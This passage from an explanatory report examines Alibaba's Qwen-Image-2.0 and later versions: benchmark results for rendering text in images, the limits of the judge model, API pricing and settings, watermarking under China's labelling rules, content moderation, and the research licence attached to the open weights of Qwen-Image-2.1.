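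In two of the editing comparisons, the models add a poem to a landscape. Li Bai's poem about the waterfall at Mount Lu has 28 characters. Seedream 5.0 Lite got one wrong, and Wan2.7 Pro wrote the poem twice. The other poem has 40 characters, several of them rare. Nano Banana Pro changed the order of the couplets, and Seedream broke the text into columns that no longer read in sequence. The team found no wrong characters in Qwen-Image-2.0's version of either poem.

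The last two comparisons test whether a subject stays the same. When the models had to put a hat on a cat, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 changed the colour and pattern of the cat's fur, and Wan2.7 Pro changed its posture. In the other example, a Colombian painter paints the person from the source photograph in a sunny Swiss landscape. Nano Banana Pro changed the person's face, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 left the person out. Qwen-Image-2.0 kept the face, the sunglasses and the pattern of the cardigan.

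These pictures show what the model can do and how its rivals can fail, but not how often either happens. The team didn't say how it picked the two poems or how many pictures it made for each prompt. Even if it had picked the poems at random, two perfect results out of two would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

The prompts aren't typical of what users ask for. The team finds fault with GPT-Image-2 in three of the four comparisons that include it. On LMArena, voters would prefer Qwen's picture over GPT-Image-2's only about 12% of the time. If that rate applied to each of these prompts, Qwen would win all three only about once in 500 attempts. The team probably chose prompts that suit its model, particularly ones with long Chinese texts.

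GPT-Image-2 is also missing from all four editing comparisons, so they don't include the model that was strongest in generation.

### An outside test of long texts

The most informative test of how well the model writes text in images is *UltraText Bench*, from October. It has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, for 24 kinds of pictures, such as menus, receipts, newspapers, comics and computer code. Each prompt gives the exact wording of 4 to 12 pieces of text, so the model doesn't have to supply any of the wording itself.

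One of the easier prompts describes a bakery. The picture must show the shop's name on a wooden sign, a slogan below it, a menu on a chalkboard and the opening hours on a small brass plate. The four texts total 423 characters.

A complete test consists of four pictures for every prompt, or 1,728 pictures per model. A judge model receives each picture along with a list of the required texts and their positions. It then rates the picture from 0 to 100 for fidelity (whether the text is correct and complete), clarity (whether it is sharp and legible), position and layout, and how naturally the text fits into the scene. The overall score is

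0.60 · fidelity + 0.30 · clarity + 0.05 · position and layout + 0.05 · scene

Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro came fourth among 24 model configurations. This table shows the top five and two older Qwen models:

| Model | Overall | Fidelity | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, low quality setting | 99.35 | 99.23 | 99.52 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.00 | 95.90 | 98.68 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 91.45 | 88.92 | 94.79 |
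| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 90.21 | 89.69 | 89.78 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 88.33 | 87.81 | 87.63 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 67.96 | 59.30 | 79.89 |
| Qwen-Image | 41.27 | 33.75 | 50.07 |

Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro scored 30 points higher for fidelity than Qwen-Image-2512, the December 2025 model, and did slightly better than the later Qwen-Image-3.0.

Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro ranks third in fidelity, just ahead of Seedream 5.0 Pro, but scores five points lower than Seedream in clarity. Its letters are therefore about as correct as Seedream's but harder to read. The autoencoder may contribute to this because it has trouble with very small characters, though the test can't separate its effect from the diffusion transformer's.

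GPT Image 2 got nearly full marks on *UltraText Bench*, even at its lowest quality setting. In Qwen's own comparisons, by contrast, it wrote gibberish on posters and made frequent errors in the *Preface*. *UltraText Bench* is better evidence of how the two models usually compare, because it has 432 prompts and no connection to Qwen's marketing.

### Can the judge read?

The test isn't fully independent of Alibaba, because its judge is Q-Judger, the model from Qwen-Image-Bench, with different instructions. Three competitors rank above Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, so the judge doesn't seem strongly biased toward Qwen, but a small bias could still affect close results, such as the 1.24-point gap between Qwen and Seedream.

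A more serious problem is that vision-language models can overlook spelling mistakes, reading a misspelled word as the correct one because they have learned which words to expect. *WeGenBench* (2026), another benchmark for image models, warns that this inflates accuracy scores. The risk may be greater here, since the judge has the intended text in advance.

*UltraText Bench* itself reports such cases. One picture of computer code got full marks although some of its small characters were visibly damaged. The judge also gave a picture of a chat zero points for accuracy and completeness even though some of the requested text was there. Ten people helped check the scores, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge.

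The ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how many errors a text contains. Because the judge doesn't count characters, a fidelity score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of the characters are correct.

### How accurate is the text?

With these limits, *UltraText Bench* gives the best available answer by length and language. Its prompts have three levels of difficulty, with more text and more separate pieces of text at each level. The character counts include spaces and punctuation, and the last three columns show overall scores:

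| Language | Average characters | Average pieces of text | Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | Qwen-Image-2512 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 490 | 4.7 | 95.74 | 86.50 | 99.73 |
| English | 1,023 | 7.1 | 85.60 | 71.57 | 99.58 |
| English | 2,387 | 9.4 | 80.59 | 42.86 | 99.36 |
| Chinese | 395 | 4.9 | 94.49 | 89.47 | 99.32 |
| Chinese | 627 | 6.2 | 92.89 | 67.44 | 99.48 |
| Chinese | 744 | 8.4 | 91.99 | 49.90 | 98.61 |

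The model writes both Chinese and English well up to about 500 characters, with scores around 95. Its Chinese remains good up to at least 750 characters, but its English gets clearly worse as the text gets longer. From the easiest level to the hardest, its score falls by only 2.5 points in Chinese, compared with 15 points in English.

This doesn't mean that the model is better at Chinese than at English. The amount of English text grows almost fivefold between the levels, while the amount of Chinese text less than doubles. At the easiest level, where the lengths are most similar, the model does slightly better in English. The harder levels also have more separate texts, so some of the decline may come from the more complicated layouts.

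Some of the longest English prompts in the test may exceed the model's limit. Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts up to 1,000 tokens, which is about 750 English words, or 4,500 characters at six per word including the space. The longest prompt contains 5,230 characters of text to write in the image, plus a description of the scene. If the system cut off such a prompt, the model couldn't have written the missing part.

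The only evidence for shorter Chinese texts is examples chosen by Qwen, such as the two poems with 28 and 40 characters. They suggest that the model can easily render a short poem without errors, but they don't show how many attempts it takes. For the 324 characters of the *Preface*, the team itself reported a handful of errors in February and "negligible" ones in May.

None of these tests measures the share of characters that the model writes correctly, or the share of pictures without any mistake. The second number matters most for many users, because even rare errors add up in a long text. If a model got 99.9% of characters right and its errors were independent, about 61% of its 490-character texts would be flawless, compared with about 9% of its 2,387-character texts. Menus and price lists made with Qwen-Image-2.0 need proofreading.

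It is still unclear how well Qwen-Image-2.0 writes rare Chinese characters. The first Qwen-Image wrote only 6.5% of them correctly on ChineseWord, and the 2026 reports on Qwen-Image-2.0 contain no score on that test. The prompts in *UltraText Bench* imitate everyday documents, which mostly use common characters.

There is even less evidence for other languages. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* claims support for "a wide range of languages" and shows a page of examples, but it gives no accuracy figures and no images from rival models for comparison.

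## Access, safeguards and later versions, February to December 2026

At launch, Qwen Chat offered a free demo of Qwen-Image-2.0, and Alibaba Cloud gave invited developers access through an API, an interface that lets other programs use the model. The Decoder reported both options in February. Alibaba Cloud has since opened the API to ordinary customers. The earliest version in its catalogue is from 3 March, three weeks after the launch.

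### Prices and versions

Alibaba Cloud sells a faster standard version and a Pro version, which it describes as the best of the 2.0 series at text and realistic textures. In December 2026, the Pro version cost 0.50 yuan per picture in the Beijing region and 0.55 yuan in the Singapore region (roughly 7 to 8 US cents), according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-image-2.0-pro*. The reseller Qubrid charges 3.5 cents for the standard version, according to its product page *qwen image 2.0*.

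The Pro version is expensive compared with Alibaba's older models. It costs 0.50 yuan per picture, while Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-image-plus* lists one older model at 0.20 yuan, with a limit of 120 requests a minute. The Pro version allows 2 requests a minute. Each request can return up to six pictures, so a customer can get at most 12 a minute. Generating the 1,728 pictures for *UltraText Bench*, with one request for four pictures for each of its 432 prompts, would take 3 hours and 36 minutes and cost 864 yuan.

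Alibaba Cloud lists three dated Pro versions, from 3 March, 22 April and 22 June. It says the April version has much better textures, lighting and materials than the March one, writes text in more languages and handles different artistic styles more evenly. It describes the June version without naming any specific changes. As of December, a customer who requests the Pro version without a date still gets the April one.

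The April version has probably had preference training, because Li and colleagues' May paper, which predates the June version, includes scores that match those of the preference-trained model.

### What customers can set

The documentation for developers, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Text-to-Image API Reference* and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image Edit API reference*, gives these options for the 2.0 models:

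| Setting | New pictures | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Source pictures | None | 1 to 3, up to 10 MB each |
| Maximum prompt length | 1,300 tokens | 1,300 tokens |
| Pictures per request | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Maximum number of pixels | 2,048 × 2,048 | 2,048 × 2,048 |
| Default number of pixels | 2,048 × 2,048 | About 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Prompt rewriting | On | On |
| Visible watermark | Off | Off |

The pictures don't have to be square. For a widescreen picture, Alibaba Cloud recommends 2,688 × 1,536 pixels, which is just within the limit.

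The default output size for edits can damage small text. If a user uploads a poster of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to change only its date, the edited poster has about a quarter of the pixels. Characters 24 pixels wide shrink to 12, which is smaller than the 16-pixel characters that the autoencoder already gets partly wrong. Users can avoid this by setting the output size themselves.

The prompt limit is 1,300 tokens, higher than the 1,000 that Qwen announced in February. This is about 975 English words, or 5,850 characters, and the service cuts off anything beyond it. The longest prompt in *UltraText Bench* may still be too long, because it asks for 5,230 characters of text in the picture, which leaves only about 600 for describing the scene.

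Prompt rewriting is on by default. In Alibaba Cloud's example, the user asks for a cheerful orange tabby cat, and the rewritten prompt adds a wooden floor, a half-open window, a green courtyard and potted plants. Alibaba Cloud recommends turning rewriting off when the details matter, which would include menus, price lists and other pictures that need exact wording. A test with the default settings measures both the image model and the language model that rewrites the prompts.

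### The weights of Qwen-Image-2.0

When Qwen-Image-2.0 came out, most users on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers, expected Alibaba to publish the weights later. According to The Decoder, they were interested because a model with 7 billion parameters is small enough for home computers and because Qwen had published the weights of its first image model.

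Qwen published the first model's weights on launch day, 4 August 2025, so launching 2.0 without weights was already a change of practice. The Decoder incorrectly says those weights came about a month after the first model's launch, which would have made a delay look normal.

Qwen published the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* in May, again without the model's weights. On the report's Hugging Face page, one reader asked whether the model would ever be open source. Another put the chance at 50%, because Qwen had recently published a report but no weights for Qwen 3.5 Omni, and weights but no report for Qwen 3.5. In August, the page still had no linked model.

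All the later evidence suggests that Alibaba never published the weights. Qubrid describes the model's licence as proprietary. In September, Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, listed four earlier Qwen image models with open weights, not including 2.0. Qwen-Image-2.1 appeared that month as an open model.

Users adapted the 2025 editing models to particular people, products or styles, but they can't do this with Qwen-Image-2.0 without the weights. Alibaba Cloud doesn't offer fine-tuning for 2.0 Pro either.

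### Filters and content checks

The first of the training data's six stages included a filter for sexual and other inappropriate pictures. A model trained on few such pictures is likely to be bad at making them. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* doesn't give the number of pictures the filter removed or missed. This kind of filter also does nothing to prevent forgery, because a fake receipt looks like the real receipts the model is supposed to learn from.

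Alibaba's service also checks automatically for harmful, illegal or inappropriate content, according to Qwen Cloud's guide for developers, *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*. The check covers the prompt, the negative prompt (a list of things the picture should not contain), any source pictures and the finished picture. If it finds a problem, the customer gets an error message instead of a picture. One error code is for suspected infringement of intellectual property.

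Alibaba Cloud also offers an optional check of source pictures for pornography and other risky content. To use it, customers must activate the service, authorize it and add an identifier to their requests.

The guide gives no error rates for the automatic check, so it's unclear how many harmful requests get through or how many harmless ones it blocks. Qwen Cloud calls the check a baseline and expects customers to review the results and tell people when content is AI-generated.

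According to the guide, the service also doesn't use inputs or outputs for training, or store them permanently after answering a request. Finished pictures, however, stay on a server for 24 hours so that the customer can download them.

### Watermarks and China's labelling rules

Customers can have the service put a visible watermark in the lower right corner of each picture. The API documentation gives the text as "Qwen-Image", while the Qwen Cloud guide gives "AI-generated" for image models in general. "AI-generated" is more useful to a viewer who has never heard of Qwen. Both sources say the watermark is off by default. When it is on, anyone can crop it out.

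China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, five months before the model's launch. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, they require both visible and invisible identifiers on all such content, including images. An invisible identifier can be a digital watermark or an entry in the file's metadata.

The default setting may be legal under an exception to the rules. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. Calling the API with the watermark off may count as such a request. Alibaba doesn't say in the model's documentation whether it relies on this exception. The rules cover services offered in mainland China, so they may not apply to foreign customers who use the Singapore region.

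The exception doesn't cover the invisible identifier. The API documentation doesn't mention one or a setting for it, though the service could add one to every file without telling the customer. Alibaba Cloud sells a separate tool that lets companies add identifiers to their own content. Metadata is easy to lose in any case, because a screenshot of a picture is a new file without the original metadata.

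### What the reports leave out about misuse

The Qwen team's technical reports on 2.0 present readable text and stable faces only as goals. They contain no tests of how easily someone could use the model to forge a document or show a real person in an invented scene, and no figures on how often it refuses such requests.

Both skills can help with deception. Garbled words used to make fake screenshots easy to recognize. The Pro version renders text well up to about 500 characters, which is more than a short chat or a payment confirmation contains. A convincing fake doesn't need perfect spelling, since real chats also contain typing errors.

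For editing, the team trained the model with a reward for keeping a person's face recognizable. In their experiments with guidance, Xu and colleagues counted it as a failure when the model could no longer depict recognizable celebrities. These choices make sense for a tool that edits holiday photographs or advertising, but the ability to reproduce a real person's face also lets a user place a politician somewhere they have never been.

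Alibaba's automatic check may stop some of these pictures, but nudity is easier to detect than a false bank message that looks ordinary, because recognizing the false message requires facts outside the picture. The filter on the training data can't help with this, so the visible label, which is optional, matters most for these pictures.

### Qwen-Image-3.0

Alibaba released Qwen-Image-3.0 in July 2026 without publishing its weights or benchmark scores. It accepts prompts of up to 4,500 tokens, or about 3,400 English words, more than three times the current limit for 2.0. A prompt that long could include several full pages of text or describe a complicated layout in much more detail.

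Like 2.0, Qwen-Image-3.0 both generates and edits images. *Qwen-Image-3.0*, a page by the access reseller Runware, lists a standard version for everyday work and a Pro version for the highest quality. The standard version accepts one to three reference images, the same as 2.0.

On *UltraText Bench*, 3.0 scored slightly lower than 2.0 Pro, but this doesn't necessarily mean that text rendering got worse. The benchmark lists the newer model as "Qwen-Image-3.0", Runware's name for the standard version, so the test may have compared a standard model with an older Pro one. The longest text in the benchmark is also only about a quarter of 3.0's limit, so the test doesn't measure how well the model handles very long prompts.

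### Qwen-Image-2.1: transparent layers and ten reference pictures

On 20 September 2026, Qwen released Qwen-Image-2.1, which had a lower version number than the release before it, and published the weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope. It was the team's first open-weight image model that could both generate and edit pictures.

The main new function is transparency. An ordinary picture stores three colour values for each pixel. Qwen-Image-2.1 can add a fourth, α, which gives the pixel's opacity from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). When a designer places such a picture on a background, the visible colour is

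visible colour = α · picture + (1 − α) · background

Suppose a pixel of tinted glass has a brightness of 0.2 and α = 0.5. On a white background (brightness 1), it appears as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. On a black background (brightness 0), it appears as 0.1.

A picture without the fourth value would contain only the 0.6, which could just as well be solid light grey. A program that cuts the glass out afterwards has to estimate how transparent it is, and the same is true of hair, smoke and soft shadows. Qwen-Image-2.1 generates α along with the colours. According to Cornelißen, it can also edit transparent layers and cut subjects out of photographs. Qwen-Image-Layered, a separate model, had already split pictures into transparent layers in December 2025.

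For edits, 2.1 accepts up to ten reference pictures, compared with three for 2.0 in Alibaba's API. A furniture shop could, for instance, supply a photograph of an empty room and nine of its products. This takes much more computation. With ten references, the transformer has to process eleven pictures including the new one, instead of four. If all of them are the same size, it makes

(11/4)² ≈ 7.6

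times as many comparisons between image tokens.

Users can also mark the area they want to change by circling it, painting over it or supplying a separate mask. With 2.0, they had to describe the area in words, which is difficult in a crowded picture. A phrase like "the third person from the left in the back row" is easier to misread than a circle around that person's head.

### What 2.1 has in common with 2.0

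The names suggest a small update, and the two models are similar in several ways:

| | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen-Image-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and editing | One set of weights | One set of weights |
| Diffusion transformer | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Layers | Not disclosed | 32 |
| Text and image tokens | Processed with shared weights | Processed with shared weights |
| Condition encoder | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL |
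| Output | Up to 2,048 × 2,048 pixels | 2K, several shapes |
| Reference pictures | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
| Transparent pictures | Not documented | Yes |
| Weights | Not published | Published |

Sources differ on what the 7 billion parameters include. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) and Cornelißen both give this figure for the part that generates the image, so it excludes the condition encoder, as it does for 2.0.

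The number of layers helps explain how Qwen made its transformer so much smaller. The first Qwen-Image had 20 billion parameters in 60 layers, each with one set of weights for text and another for images. This gives roughly

20 billion / (60 × 2) ≈ 167 million parameters per set

Qwen-Image-2.1 has one shared set in each of its 32 layers:

7 billion / 32 ≈ 219 million parameters per set

The newer model therefore has about half as many layers, and each set of weights is somewhat larger. If 2.0 has the same structure, sharing the weights and halving the number of layers would explain the whole reduction in size.

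Version 2.1 can produce transparent pictures, which require four output values per pixel, so Qwen must have changed or replaced at least part of 2.0's autoencoder. Tests of 2.0 are therefore only a rough guide to 2.1, and tests of 2.1 don't show how good 2.0 was.

### On home computers and in tests

Martindale reports that 2.1 runs on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and makes a picture in under 30 seconds. That is at least 120 pictures an hour. Alibaba Cloud would charge 60 yuan for 120 pictures made with 2.0 Pro.

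The RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory. If the parts of 2.1 are as large as those of 2.0, the condition encoder (16 GB) and the transformer (14 GB) don't fit on the card together. They can still run one after the other, because the program can remove the encoder from memory once it has processed the prompt, which makes room for the transformer. Users with smaller cards can try a compressed version, such as the one from Unsloth. At half a byte per parameter, the transformer takes up about 3.5 GB, usually with some loss of quality.

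The model's image quality is less certain. An article on gen-ai.news (2026) repeats Alibaba's claim that the model matches or beats several closed models. Martindale says the claim that it beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 is based on Alibaba's internal benchmarks.

That would be a big improvement in a few months, since in May the human experts behind Qwen-Image-Bench rated Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro well below Nano Banana 2.0. A result on the developer's own benchmark needs support from blind votes or an outside test. The weights are open, so other researchers can run such tests without Alibaba's help.

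### The research licence

Cornelißen considers the licence the real news about 2.1. Qwen had released its first image model under Apache 2.0, and Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered and Qwen-Image-2512 had the same licence. Qwen-Image-2.1 comes with the Qwen Research License Agreement, and Section 2 allows people to use, copy, change and distribute the model "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". Anyone who wants to use it commercially has to email Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory and ask for a separate licence.

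| | Apache 2.0 | Qwen research licence |
|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing the model and sharing the result | Allowed | Allowed for non-commercial purposes |
| Use in paid work or a product | Allowed | Requires a separate licence |
| Selling access to the model | Allowed | Requires a separate licence |

A university can compare 2.1 with other models, and a company can test whether it would be useful. But a design agency needs Alibaba's permission to make a client's poster with the downloaded model, and a small software company needs it to build the model into a photo app. Cornelißen doesn't give a price for a commercial licence.

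TechNode calls 2.1 "open-source", but under the usual definition, open-source licences must allow commercial use. "Open weights" is more accurate.

The main objection is that a business that built its software around the earlier models because they were free to use can't just replace them with Qwen-Image-2.1. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, also mentions observers who pointed out the licence change.

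Cornelißen expects many teams to stay with the older models even though they are weaker. These models are legally safe because their Apache licence can't be withdrawn from people who follow its terms. But the teams could give up considerable quality, especially in rendering text. Qwen-Image-2512, the newest image generator under Apache 2.0, did much worse than 2.0 Pro on *UltraText Bench*. If 2.1 renders text about as well as 2.0 Pro, businesses without a commercial licence are missing most of Qwen's progress in 2026.

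Alibaba doesn't appear to have given a reason for the change, but it may have been money. Under Apache 2.0, any hosting company could sell access to the model without paying Alibaba, while under the research licence commercial users have to go through Alibaba's own API or its licensing office. This is a guess, but the timing fits, since Alibaba began selling 2.1 through its API three weeks later.

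Qwen had used this restrictive licence for some models well before it applied it to image generation. In February 2025, Hugging Face user goodev noted in a question titled *Licensing of Qwen2.5-VL* that the model page named the Qwen research licence, while the code repository seemed to be under Apache 2.0.

### Safeguards and open weights

Publishing the weights also changes which safeguards apply. Alibaba runs its automatic checks and adds the service's watermark on its own servers, so neither applies to someone who runs 2.1 at home. That person can make a fake screenshot without any company seeing the prompt or the result.

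The licence gives Alibaba a legal claim against a business that uses the model without permission, but it is a poor substitute because someone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to care about its terms. A filter on the training data does stay effective in a downloaded model, at least until someone trains the model further on the kind of picture the filter removed.

All of this also applies to the 2025 models, which already had open weights, but they were much worse at long text. If 2.1 is close to 2.0 Pro at long text, people can now make believable documents and screenshots on their own computers. Qwen has published no assessment of that risk.

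### Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo and the Pro version

On 11 October, Alibaba's Qwen platform added two more versions of the model, 2.1 Pro and 2.1-Turbo, to its API. The platform recommends them for design, online shops and content creation, according to *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. Qwen also published Turbo's weights that day. The article doesn't mention open weights for Pro or specify Turbo's licence.

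Turbo has the same 7-billion-parameter architecture as 2.1 but generates and edits pictures in only eight denoising steps, still at 2K resolution. The standard version of 2.0 takes 40 steps, so Turbo needs about a fifth as many passes through the transformer, or a tenth if that version also has to compute guidance separately.

Qwen could have cut the number of steps further. It had already reduced 2.0 to four steps in May, as The Decoder reported, but this made the model's text less accurate. Eight steps give the model more chances to correct small strokes, which may be why Qwen chose a slower version for the public release, although the DoNews article gives no reason.

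Alibaba does not seem to have released a newer Qwen image model by early December. Alibaba Cloud was still selling 2.0 Pro then, at the same price for all three dated versions.
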